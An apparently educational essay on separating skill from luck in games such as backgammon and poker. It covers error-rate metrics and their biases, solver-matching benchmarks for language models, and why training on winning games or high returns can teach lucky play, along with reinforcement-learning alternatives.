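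Some matches also involve harder decisions than others. In *Normalizing Errors*, Zare (2006) analysed 227 of his matches. His error rate, measured on a different scale from PR, was 1.71 in one-point matches, about half his rate in longer ones. His opponents' rate was 6.29 in one-point matches and 11.17 in longer ones. One-point matches are easier because there is no doubling and gammons don't count, so a player could roughly halve their error rate by changing format.

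The same is true in chess. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) classifies positions by the share of legal moves that are blunders. An increase of 0.2 in that share had a larger effect on how often people blundered than a 600-point difference in their ratings.

People also disagree about what to divide a player's total error by. The program Snowie divided it by all the moves both players made, including forced ones, while GNU Backgammon's *Checker play statistics* divides by the player's own unforced moves. Zare defends Snowie's method because a player's style affects how many choices each side gets. Suppose Ann attacks and faces 40 decisions, while leaving Ben only 25. If she gives up 0.44 points in total and he gives up 0.30, her PR is 5.5 and his is 6.0, so she gets the better (lower) PR despite giving up more. In chess, a player can lower their average error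 by prolonging a drawn position, so *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) proposes using the total instead.

### Bias towards the judging program

The main objection to error rates is that the reference player counts a good move as an error when it evaluates that move wrongly. This objection came up when Snowie judged Jellyfish.

| Move | True equity | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 |
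| B | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The judge records an error of 0.04 for A, the perfect play, and no error for B, which gives up 0.03. A program that chooses its moves using the judge's estimates will always get perfect marks, as GNU Backgammon did in the game Shaw described.

GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* warns users that error totals can favour the weaker player. The program can play at "0-ply", with no look-ahead, or at "2-ply", which looks two turns ahead and is clearly stronger. But if the 0-ply version analyses a game between the two, its error totals will favour the 0-ply player. Whenever the 2-ply player finds a better move by looking ahead, the analysis counts that move as an error.

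A reference player can also wrongly count people's moves as errors. Woolsey (2001), in *When God is Wrong*, used Snowie to analyse his matches, then ran rollouts of moves he doubted were errors. In one position, Snowie's evaluation put his move 0.209 points behind the move it ranked first, but the rollout put his move 0.058 ahead. Woolsey selected examples where the rollout reversed Snowie's evaluation; most of the time, the two agreed.

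A rollout is better evidence than an evaluation, but it can share the judge's bias. Woolsey points out that a program that misunderstands a type of position will also misplay it during the rollout. Strehl describes a roll of 5-2 that eXtreme Gammon and PureTD would play differently. Rollouts by eXtreme Gammon put PureTD's choice at least 0.2 points behind, while rollouts by PureTD put it about 0.1 points ahead.

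Backgammon Galaxy, a playing site, compared programs' equity estimates with rollouts on 1,721 positions. At their 3-ply settings, eXtreme Gammon and GNU Backgammon were each more accurate than the other when judged by their own rollouts. The average deviation from eXtreme Gammon's rollouts was 0.0451 points for eXtreme Gammon, slightly less than the 0.0453 for GNU Backgammon. The average deviation from GNU Backgammon's rollouts was 0.0399 for GNU Backgammon and 0.0420 for eXtreme Gammon.

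A stronger judge can also reveal mistakes in an older one. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* reports studies in which Michael Depreli collected positions from 500 games and used rollouts to score each program's choices. The 2010 study used GNU Backgammon's rollouts. New rollouts by eXtreme Gammon 2 in 2012 showed errors totalling 6.3 points in the old rollouts, more than the 4.2 points in eXtreme Gammon 2's own best evaluations. The measured errors of its predecessor, eXtreme Gammon 1, fell by 12% to 19%, depending on the setting. Some of that fall may be bias in favour of eXtreme Gammon 1, since the same developer made both programs.

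### How much the bias matters

For most people, the bias is small compared with the noise. In the 2012 figures on eXtreme Gammon's *Independent Studies* page, the program had a PR of 0.11 at its best setting and 0.45 at its 3-ply setting. These figures suggest that the bias is a few tenths of a PR point at most, though they aren't a strict limit, because a judge can pick the right move and still misjudge how bad the others are. Madsen's PR for a single match, by comparison, can easily be off by 2. By his formula, reducing the margin of error to 0.45 would take about 30 matches of 17 points.

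Strehl's tests of programs show how well error rates can predict results. PureTD, playing with no look-ahead, had a PR of 0.80 as judged by eXtreme Gammon's best setting. Strehl also measured the PRs of the programs below and had them play millions of games against PureTD.

| Program | PR | Gap from PureTD | Points lost to PureTD per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Backgammon, no look-ahead | 2.21 | 1.41 | 85 |
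| Open Sage, no look-ahead | 2.11 | 1.31 | 80 |
| GNU Backgammon, one turn of look-ahead | 1.25 | 0.45 | 27 |
| Open Sage, one turn of look-ahead | 1.24 | 0.44 | 24 |
| PureTD variant with a standard doubling formula | 1.13 | 0.33 | 15 |

The programs rank in the same order on both measures. In the first four rows, a difference of one PR point corresponds to 54 to 61 points per 1,000 games.

Measuring error rates takes far fewer games than comparing results. Each PR came from 1,000 games that a program played against itself. The margin of error on the gap between two such PRs was about 0.07, or roughly 4 points per 1,000 games. Strehl needed two million games between Open Sage and PureTD to get the same precision from results alone.

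When players are close in strength, error rates can mispredict the result, as in the last row. At 60 points per 1,000 games for each PR point, the gap of 0.33 implies a loss of about 20 points for the variant. Strehl also used GNU Backgammon to evaluate the decisions on which the two programs differed, and those evaluations imply a loss of about 9. The actual loss was 15, so the first estimate was about 5 points too high and the second about 6 too low. Noise may explain part of the discrepancy.

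Luck-adjusted scores are the better choice here because a value function's mistakes don't bias them. Strehl used them to test whether further training improved PureTD. Over a million test games with duplicate dice, the last round of training improved its score by 0.5 ± 0.3 points per 1,000 games. That is less than 0.01 on the PR scale, far too small to detect reliably with an error rate.

With that much luck removed, matching the precision of the PR comparison would take only about 5,000 games. Most other comparisons would need more, because these two programs were nearly identical and could replay the same dice. People also play far fewer games than programs do.

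For people, an error rate is usually more informative than a luck-adjusted score over a few matches. It also gives each player a separate score and identifies the decisions to study. For strong programs, or anyone whose style the judge may misjudge, luck-adjusted scores are safer if there are enough games. When the two methods disagree about one match, as they did for Jellyfish and Snowie, noise is a likely explanation, but if they still disagree over thousands of games, the judge is probably wrong about something.

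### Errors at different match scores

A mistake late in a match usually lowers a player's chance of winning the match more than the same mistake early on. In Madsen's example, choosing the wrong checker lowers that chance by 4.6 percentage points when both players need one point, which is 16 times as much as when both need 25. If we measure errors by how much they lower this chance and add them up, the last few games will dominate the total.

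Programs therefore convert match-winning chances to a scale that resembles a money game. If m is the player's chance of winning the match, and m₋ and m₊ are the chances after losing or winning the current stake, the converted equity is

2 × (m − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋) − 1.

Losing the stake counts as −1 and winning it counts as +1. The error in the example is now 0.093 at every score, which helps a player find the same weakness wherever it appears.

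The conversion can also make identical errors look different. Suppose a player who needs three points is offered a double in a position with a 21.2% chance of winning. If accepting means playing for the match and refusing leaves the opponent one point from victory, the player should refuse, because the chance of winning the match is then 24.9%. Accepting lowers that chance by 3.7 percentage points.

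| Situation | Match-winning chance after losing or winning the current stake | Converted error |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent needs 2 and makes the first double | 24.9% or 50.0% | 0.296 |
| Opponent needs 3 and redoubles from 2 to 4 | 24.9% or 75.1% | 0.148 |

The same choice loses 3.7 points in both rows, but the error is twice as large in the first row because 3.7 points is a larger share of that row's smaller range.

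A lower converted error rate therefore doesn't always mean that a player gave up less of their chance of winning the match. Zare gives a case in which one player makes an error of 0.100 on an initial double and the other makes an error of 0.040 when the stake is already 2. Each error gives up about a 1% chance of winning the match. Adding up the match-winning chances each player lost is a better way to find out who played better in a particular match, while converted errors are more useful for finding out what to practise.

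Zare suggests choosing a standard mistake and rescaling errors so that this mistake counts the same at every score. One way of misplaying an opening 3-1 is an error of 0.390 in a money game but 0.195 in a one-point match, so he would double all errors in one-point matches. This would bring his own error rate in those matches close to his usual one, but it wouldn't remove the distortion in the doubling example.

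### Deliberate errors

Error rates also don't account for who the opponent is. *Game Intelligence* (2023) identifies this as a common limitation of engine-based measures, which value a move as if the engine were playing against itself. Suppose, as before, that Ann gives up 0.05 points on purpose to set Ben a difficult problem. If he gets such problems wrong 30% of the time and loses 0.25 points when he does, she gains 0.075 on average and comes out 0.025 ahead. The judge still records an error of 0.05, the same as if she had misjudged the position. To find out whether such errors help her against Ben, we need her luck-adjusted results against him.

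Whether a play is an error can also depend on the player's own later decisions. Strehl describes a position in which Zdenek Zizka, one of the world's best players, owned the doubling cube and chose to run with two checkers instead of attacking. Running wins 70.9% of games, compared with 67.9% for attacking, and it wins more gammons and loses fewer. But eXtreme Gammon counted running as an error of 0.067, because attacking makes the right to redouble much more valuable. For a player who would never redouble, running would be better by about 0.103.

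### Tests that match a solver's choice

A simpler way to judge decisions is to count how often a player picks the same action as a strong program. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests language models this way on 11,000 poker situations, taking the correct answers from programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. One score counts matching actions, and a stricter one also requires the right bet size.

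They balanced the correct answers among folding, checking, calling, and betting or raising. Otherwise, a model could have scored close to 90% by always folding. Equilibrium play often mixes several actions, so they kept only situations in which one action had a probability above 50%.

That doesn't make the other actions mistakes. At equilibrium, all the actions that a player mixes have the same expected value. In the earlier poker example with a $100 pot, suppose the opponent bets $50 instead of $100. At equilibrium, a quarter of the bets are bluffs and you call two thirds of the time. Calling is worth 0.25 × 150 − 0.75 × 50 = $0, the same as folding, but a matching test marks every call as right and every fold as wrong.

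| What you do when facing the bet | Score on a matching test | Cost against an equilibrium opponent | Cost against the best punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call two thirds of the time (equilibrium) | 67% | $0 | $0 |
| Always call | 100% | $0 | About $8 a hand |

The exploitable policy gets full marks and the equilibrium policy gets 67%. Folding here doesn't reduce a player's expected winnings against an equilibrium opponent, but it loses as many marks as folding an unbeatable hand. In situations like this one, a player can minimise losses against an equilibrium opponent without doing well on Zhuang and colleagues' test, contrary to what they argue.

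In the paper's experiments, the share of reference actions a model matched predicted the winner among versions of the same model, but not against GPT-4. Llama-3-8B, a small model, was trained on situations similar to those in the test, and three versions saved during training matched 61%, 70% and 81% of the actions. When these versions played each other, the one with the higher match rate won by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands. But GPT-4, which had matched only 66%, beat the best version by 22 big blinds per 100 hands.

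That defeat is weak evidence, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands. With the standard deviation of 190 used earlier for two-player poker, the standard error would be about 60 big blinds per 100 hands. Still, Zhuang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the smaller model lost because GPT-4 often made a bet that equilibrium players rarely make, and the training data had hardly prepared the smaller model for it. GPT-4 won all 15 hands in which it made that bet. Provost and colleagues object more generally that handpicked situations don't cover everything a player can face.

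A better measure would record how much expected value each action gives up, as backgammon error rates do. Choosing any action from the equilibrium mix would then not count as an error, and serious mistakes would count for more than small ones. This measure would still miss mistakes in how often a player chooses each action, so it can't replace a measure of exploitability. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) describes how to turn a solver's probabilities into a readable decision tree, so that language models can use the whole mix, not only its most common action.

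### Games without a strong reference player

In a small enough game, researchers can compute the equilibrium and use it to judge decisions. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate 50 new two-player card games with hidden information, and solved 27 of them. It scored 66,306 decisions by language models by how much expected value each gave up against an equilibrium opponent. GPT-6 Astra gave up no expected value on 99.1% of its decisions.

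The five leading models chose a best action 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third. The three weakest models fell from 89% to 69%. But the figures for the hardest third come from only two of its 16 games, because the researchers couldn't solve the rest on a single machine.

The models rarely varied their actions as an equilibrium player would, which this kind of scoring can't detect. Shadarevian and colleagues separately estimated that an opponent could exploit this to gain only about 0.06 chips a deal against the best models and 0.13 against the weakest. The three weakest were already losing 0.88 chips a deal to the equilibrium player, so choosing actions with lower expected value mattered more than failing to vary them.

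For games too large to solve, Shadarevian and colleagues could rank the models only by having them play each other, using duplicate deals to reduce luck. Rankings from the original 50 games predicted results on ten new games with a rank correlation of 0.96. Performance on solved games may therefore be a useful guide to performance on similar games too large to solve, but it can't show whether a particular move in them was a mistake.

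Developers can also build a better judge by using more computing time on fewer decisions. Depreli's 500 games were too few to rank the programs by results, so Depreli rolled out only the positions on which the programs disagreed, which numbered 626 in the 2005 study. This method can't find mistakes that all the programs share, because it skips positions on which they agree.

If several judges are available, an evaluator can count a move as an error only when all of them value it well below the best alternative. This would miss small errors but make the verdict depend less on one program's style. With enough games, the evaluator can also check whether players with lower error rates win more, as Strehl's results let us do for eXtreme Gammon. If they don't win more, the error rate mostly measures agreement with the judge.

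## Why copying winning games can teach bad play

A developer with a large collection of games can train a program to play like the winners without grading the decisions. This builds outcome bias into the training, because it keeps lucky moves and discards unlucky ones.

### Two ways to copy success

In the simplest version, the developer keeps the games that ended in a win and trains a program to make the same moves. Let π₀ be the policy that played the games. By Bayes' rule, a perfect copy of the winners plays action a in position s with probability

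π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s).

Actions that win more often than the old policy's average become more common, and the others become rarer.

In the other version, the developer keeps every game and labels it with its return. The developer trains a model to predict the action from the position and the return, then requests a high return when the model plays. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) explains that a game with a mediocre return is still a perfect example of how to get a mediocre return. Decision Transformer, a system from 2021, uses this method with the kind of neural network found in language models.

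Both methods are popular because they need only ordinary supervised learning, without a value function. They rely on the assumption that moves that produced a result once will produce it again.

### A model that keeps gambling

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example where that assumption fails. A player chooses once between a safe action and two gambles, and the training data come from random choices.

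| Action | Share of all games | Chance of a return of 1 | Average return | Share of games that returned 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1/3 | 100% | 1 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1/3 | 50% | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | 1/3 | 0% | −5 | 0 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. For the first gamble, it is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0) = 1/3.

When the developer requests a return of 1, the model therefore takes the first gamble a third of the time. Its average return is

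2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17,

although the safe action would have returned 1 every time.

More data can't fix this, because the model's prediction is already correct. A third of the games that returned 1 did include the gamble. The mistake is to use that prediction as a policy. The selected games also don't show how much the gamble loses when it fails. An average of −2.5 means that a failed gamble loses 6, but the games that returned 1 would be the same if it lost 6,000.

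Asking a model for the highest return in the data can be even worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always returns 10 and another returns 100 1% of the time and 0 otherwise. Every game that returned 100 used the second action, so a model asked for 100 always chooses it and averages 1.

### When the selected games aren't the real goal

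For any two actions a and b, selection changes their relative frequency by a simple factor:

P(a | kept) / P(b | kept) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] × [P(kept | a) / P(kept | b)].

Training on kept games favors an action only for raising the chance that its game is kept. If the developer keeps games for a reason that differs from the real goal, a bad action can raise that chance more than a good one.

Suppose a developer keeps only the poker hands that a player won. A player who folds never wins the hand, so the collection contains no folds and a program that copies it will never fold. In the earlier example of a $100 bet into a $100 pot, calling loses $40 on average if the opponent bluffs only 20% of the time, but every hand in the collection from that situation would show a call.

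*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a way to avoid this. The developer rescales all returns to run from 0 to 1, then labels each game a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the poker example, a successful call scores 1, a failed call 0 and a fold 1/3. Calls count as successes 20% of the time and folds 33% of the time. If the original player called and folded equally often, folds make up 62.5% of the kept hands.

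Developers more often keep every game above some score. Russo tests this with 100 options. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but usually give a result near 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9, and its results are rarely far from that. These are the approximate chances of passing two thresholds.

| Threshold | Best option | Typical volatile option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | 6% |

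A threshold of 0.80 favours the best option more than its average alone would. At a threshold of 0.99, the volatile options pass about four times as often as the best option, and copying the selected games makes play worse.

### When winning is the real goal

Russo also proves a result in favour of copying winners. If the developer keeps exactly the games that achieved the real goal, a perfect copy of them never succeeds less often than the policy that produced the data. For a single decision, the gain is easy to calculate. If Q is an action's chance of winning and V is the old policy's average, the new chance of winning is

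V + Var(Q) / V,

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q across the actions the old policy takes. The gain can't be negative, but in a game with a lot of luck it can be tiny.

If players in the data chose equally often between the two backgammon moves that win 55% and 50% of the time, a program that copies the winners picks the better move 52.4% of the time. Its chance of winning rises from 52.5% to 52.6%, which is about 5% of the gain from always picking the better move. If the program then plays new games and the developer repeats the process, each round multiplies the odds of picking the better move by 1.1. It takes about 31 rounds for the program to pick that move 95% of the time.

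Those figures assume unlimited data. In a limited collection, chance can hide a shift from 50% to 52.4%. Distinguishing the two takes about 1,700 wins containing this decision, by the usual sample-size calculation, and few backgammon positions after the opening recur that often. So a real program has to generalise from similar positions, and some of what it learns from a small collection will be noise.

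The guarantee also compares the copy with the average player in the data, not the best one. Yang and colleagues test a case with two options. One wins 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the data, and the other wins 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Each accounts for half of the wins, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A program that copies the wins therefore chooses each option half the time and wins half its games.

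Yang and colleagues call this highly suboptimal, because always choosing the better option would win 90% of games. But the players in the data won only 18%, so the copy plays much better than they did. Repeating the process with new games would raise the win rate to 82% and then 89%. Whether copying winners counts as a failure here depends on whether the developer can collect new games.

### Which outcomes a model can reach reliably

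In return-conditioned training, the developer requests a particular outcome and expects to get it, not just an improvement. Paster and colleagues prove when this is possible, assuming unlimited data and a model that has learned the data perfectly and remembers the whole game so far.

Let τ be a complete game and I(τ) the label the developer gives it, such as its return. The model can reach the label z every time if and only if, at every step,

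P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, I(τ) = z),

where the s terms are positions and the a terms are actions. In words, once we know everything that has happened so far, learning that the game will end with label z must tell us nothing about the next random event.

The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of each action and each dice throw or card. Training on the selected games reproduces their action probabilities, but it can't change the probabilities of the dice or cards, because the program doesn't control them. If the selected games have unusual dice, no policy could produce such games as often in real play.

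A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling example, because the first gamble pays half the time in reality but every time in the selected games. "Ann won" also fails it in backgammon, because knowing that Ann won makes it more likely that her next roll was good. "Ann took the safe action" passes, because it depends only on her choice.

Paster and colleagues first claimed that a model needed to see only the current position. The requirement about memory came later, after Yang and colleagues found a counterexample in a game with no randomness. A player chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the label records whether the two choices matched. In the games where they matched, each choice is 0 half the time. A model that copies those games without remembering its first choice will choose 0 half the time each time, so its two choices will match only half the time.

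### ESPER

One way to apply the theorem is to replace a game's return with a label that doesn't depend on luck. ESPER, a method from Paster and colleagues, does this in three steps.

1. A neural network sorts the games into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the player's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network predict the next position. A cluster of lucky games would help the second network, so the training discourages it.
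2. The program calculates the average return in each cluster and gives that average to every game in the cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned model learns to predict actions from the position and this new label.

In the gambling example, each ideal cluster contains one action, and the clusters' average returns are 1, −2.5 and −5. A lucky gamble is now labeled −2.5, so a model asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe action.

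Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two board games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. The first player could guarantee a win by playing carefully, or could stack pieces in that column and win only if the opponent failed to block. Half of the training games came from a nearly perfect player and half from one who only stacked. If stacking wins a fifth of the time and careful play always wins, one in six of the wins in the training games comes from stacking.

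The other game was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles and a new tile appears at random after each move. The player won by making a 128 tile. The training games came from a mixture of an expert program and a random one.

The table shows each method's best average return, where 1 is the maximum. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each action from the same data.

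| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper reports that the model averaged at most 0.2. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than all of these figures. In 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000, as the theory predicts.

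ESPER has practical weaknesses. If the second network can't learn to predict the game, it can't detect which clusters contain information about luck. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to the settings, and different runs can produce different clusters. Paster and colleagues ran each test only three times, so the smaller differences in the table are less certain.

### Other ways to remove the luck

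Yang and colleagues raise two further objections to ESPER. ESPER checks whether a label reveals the next position but not whether the label reveals a random reward, such as the payout of a slot machine. It also gives the same label to any two clusters with the same average return, so a model may blend two styles of play that work well only when kept separate.

Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, gives each game a learned label z that describes how the player behaved. The training requires the label to share no information with the next reward or position, given the history h and the action:

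MI(rₜ; z | h, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁; z | h, aₜ) = 0,

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A separate network estimates the average return for each label. At playing time, the program samples many labels and follows the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained program will actually achieve that estimate on average.

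In the test with the 90% and 10% options, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result from the same 1,000 samples. In FrozenLake, a game in which the player sometimes slips sideways on ice, it did about as well as Decision Transformer when 30% random moves were mixed into the training games. With 70% random moves, it still played reasonably well, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying every game. However, Dichotomy of Control can't reliably combine the good opening of one game with the good ending of another.

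*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler approach for self-driving cars. The program uses returns only over stretches of driving where chance matters little, and imitates an expert everywhere else. This raised the driving score by 5.2 points in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones. This approach would probably help less in backgammon, because the dice matter on nearly every turn and the program would mostly imitate the expert.

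### Language models trained on their own successes

Developers of language models often train a model further on its own best answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. For *Marathoner* (2026), developers had the model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs. They then trained another model on the 40,820 attempts that passed every test, about a quarter of the total.

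The method can work well. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) found that models became much better at planning problems after repeated training on the ones that earlier versions had solved.

The argument about lucky dice doesn't apply directly to tasks where a language model writes an answer. Russo points out that the only "environment" in these tasks is the text so far, and each new word is added to it. A model that learns to write the same words will therefore get the same result.

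A model can still be lucky in its own random choice of words, for example by guessing an answer after faulty reasoning. Copying that attempt will reproduce the right answer to the same question, but the faulty reasoning may fail on the next one. Developers have tried two precautions:

- *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four attempts at each question and favours questions on which the successful attempts agree.
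- *ClawTrack* (2026) also has a grader score the steps, and keeps an attempt only if the result is correct and the average score is at least 0.65.

Neither checking whether attempts agree nor using a grader fully solves the problem in a game of chance. Four attempts can agree on a bad backgammon move, and a grader may be biased in the same way as any other reference player.

When a language model plays poker, the cards are again part of the environment, so the original argument applies in full. Two recent poker projects avoided selecting by results. *SpinGPT* (Maugin and Cazenave, 2025) trained a language model on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional, whether or not he won the hands, and then on hands from a program that computes near-equilibrium play. The final model beat the version trained only on Maugin's decisions by 13.2 ± 7.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000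 hands.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) also took the actions in their training examples from a solver. They scored individual decisions instead of game results, which they describe as sparse and noisy rewards.

These projects show that developers have alternatives to selecting winners, but they don't measure how much harm selecting winners would do. Researchers could measure it by training one copy of a model on all of a strong player's hands and another on an equal number of winning hands, then comparing their luck-adjusted scores against the same opponents. The second copy would probably fold far too rarely.

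### When filtering is harmless

Selecting good results is safe when chance hardly affects them. In a fully deterministic game, every return meets the theorem's condition, because there are no random events that could influence it. ESPER then puts each game in its own cluster and becomes ordinary return-conditioned training. Most early tests of Decision Transformer used simulated robots and Atari games with little or no randomness, which is why they didn't expose the problem.

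In a game of chance, a developer can make selection safer by replaying the same decision many times and selecting on the average. Suppose we play each action in the gambling example k times and keep it only if its average return is 1. The safe action always passes. The first gamble passes only if it pays every time, so its share of the kept actions is

1 / (2ᵏ + 1).

With one play, this is the original one third. With ten, it is about 0.1%.

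Close decisions need many more replays. By the usual 95% test, telling the backgammon move that wins 55% of the time from the one that wins 50% takes about 770 replays of each. A computer can easily run that many for a few positions, as in backgammon rollouts, but not for every move in a large collection.

Using the same luck for both alternatives can reduce the number. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that answer questions with a search engine. The method replays an attempt with one decision changed, but keeps the random numbers that determine the model's later word choices. If both versions succeed or both fail, the decision gets no credit or blame. Reusing the random numbers instead of drawing fresh ones reduced the share of decisions credited in the wrong direction from 21.7% to 6.9%. The search engine always gave the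 same results for the same query, so all the luck came from the model. In backgammon, a program would have to reuse the dice as well, which has the same drawback as duplicate dice.

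## Training signals that credit the decision

Copying winning games goes wrong because it ignores lost games and the size of the losses. Reinforcement learning uses every game. A program plays, receives a reward such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Over enough games, the average reward that follows a move approaches the move's expected value, so the program doesn't end up favoring lucky moves the way a person with outcome bias would. Luck still makes the learning slower and less stable.

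### Learning from raw wins

Let J be a policy's expected return and R the return of one game. The policy-gradient formula is

∇J = E[R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | Iₜ)],

where the sum runs over the program's own actions and ∇ is the change in the policy's settings that raises a quantity fastest. After each game, the program makes the actions it took slightly more likely, in proportion to R. The dice affect R, but the average on the right covers every way they can fall.

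Take the two backgammon moves that win 55% and 50% of the time, and a program that chooses each equally often. Let its one setting be the log-odds of choosing the better move. A win after the better move changes the setting by +0.5, a win after the worse move changes it by −0.5, and a loss changes nothing (all multiplied by a small step size). The average change is

0.5 × 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.0125,

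which is in the right direction. But the standard deviation of a single change is 0.36, or 29 times the average. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes about 3,200 games before the average change reliably favours the better move. A program that takes large steps after a few games can easily drift towards the worse move, and it then plays the better one less often and learns less about it.

With wins worth 1 and losses worth 0, each change is the same as a small step of copying the wins. But the program then plays new games with its new policy, and it can also learn from rewards of different sizes. In the poker example where a call loses $40 on average, a program that copies winning hands never folds. A program that learns from the number of chips it wins or loses calls less and less often, because gaining $200 one time in five doesn't make up for losing $100 the other four times.

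### Subtracting a baseline

A developer can reduce the noise by replacing R with R − b, where the baseline b is roughly the return the program expected. This adds no bias as long as b doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1:

Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

In the backgammon example, the natural baseline is the average winning chance, 0.525. The average change is still 0.0125, but its standard deviation falls to 0.25, so about 1,500 games are enough instead of 3,200. Scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 would help nearly as much, because the average reward would then be close to zero.

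The remaining noise comes from the dice rolled after the move. If training used the move's true winning chance instead of the game's result, every game would change the setting by exactly 0.0125, so one game would show the right direction. No perfect evaluator exists for backgammon, so developers use estimates of that chance. The main training methods differ in where those estimates come from.

### TD-Gammon

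Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned its estimates by playing against itself. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an earlier program, BKG, had some success with hand-written rules, and TD-Gammon reached world-champion level with a small neural network.

Its method, temporal-difference learning, compares each position with the next one instead of waiting for the end of the game. If V(s) is the program's value for a position and V(s′) its value for the next, the update is

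V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)],

where α is a small step size. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of V(s′). If the program values a position at 0.2 and the next one at 0.3, and α is 0.1, it raises the first value to 0.21. When the values are right for the current policy, good and bad rolls cancel out and the values stay where they are on average. When a value is too low, the positions that follow are better than expected on average, and the updates raise it.

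One roll adds much less noise than a whole game. In the match between Jellyfish and Snowie, the five rolls listed earlier moved the equity by 0.03 to 0.48 points, while the result had to differ from the starting value by a full point.

Under this method, a good move is one that leads to the position with the highest estimated value, assuming both sides continue with the current policy, so the standard changes as the program improves. The program also learns partly from its own estimates, so an error in one position's value can spread to earlier positions until enough actual results correct it. Schmid points out that TD-Gammon used its learned values inside a search, which can catch some of these errors during play.

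### Learning from other players' games

A program can't simply use old games in this way, because the players in them made later choices that the program would not make. If a player opened well and then blundered, the final result makes the opening look worse than it would be for a stronger player.

Pan and Schölkopf solve this with their equation for skill and luck. Ignoring discounting, their program looks for a value function V, skill terms A and luck terms B that minimise

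E[(return − V(s₀) − ΣA − ΣB)²].

The skill terms must average zero under the policy being evaluated, and the luck terms must average zero under the game's own probabilities. Without the second condition, the luck terms could account for every result. The equation holds for any game, whoever played it, so the method can learn from old games without knowing the players' policies. Ann's later blunder has its own skill term, so it doesn't count against her opening.

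The condition on luck is hard to enforce when the probabilities are unknown. Pan and Schölkopf train another network to sort possible next events into a limited number of types, which takes extra computation. A backgammon program wouldn't need the extra network, because it can average over the 21 distinct rolls.

They tested the method on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some of which include randomness. Each program trained for 10 million frames, with 20 runs per setting. In the deterministic games, adding skill terms helped a lot and adding luck terms made no difference, as the theory predicts. In the random games, adding skill terms helped, and adding luck terms as well improved results further. An older method called Tree Backup did about as well as theirs in the deterministic games but hardly better than no correction in the random ones. None of these is a dice or card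 game, but the comparison is good evidence that accounting for luck improves what a program learns, as well as how precisely we can score it.

### Regret as a target

All these signals favour the action with the highest expected value against the current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, that can make two programs learning against each other cycle through rock, paper and scissors without settling on a strategy. Poker researchers more often train on regret, which measures how much better a player would have done by always choosing a particular action.

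Suppose Ann starts by playing each action a third of the time against Ben, who plays rock half the time. She averages 0, so her regret for each action equals its value against him: 0 for rock, +0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors. A rule called regret matching sets the next policy in proportion to the positive regrets. Only paper's is positive, so Ann now always plays paper.

Ben has no positive regrets yet and keeps his usual mix, which loses 0.25 a round against paper. His regrets become −0.75 for rock, +0.25 for paper and +1.25 for scissors, so he next plays scissors five times in six. The two players keep changing their play in response to each other, but their average policies over all the rounds approach the equilibrium, which is to play each move one third of the time.

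Counterfactual regret minimisation does this at every information set. If vₜ(I, a) is the value of action a in round t of training and vₜ(I) the value of the policy in use, the regret is

Σ [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)],

with each value weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponents' choices lead to I. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy approaches an equilibrium. Good play under this signal means play that leaves nothing to regret against opponents who are also improving, so a program doesn't learn to depend on one opponent's mistakes.

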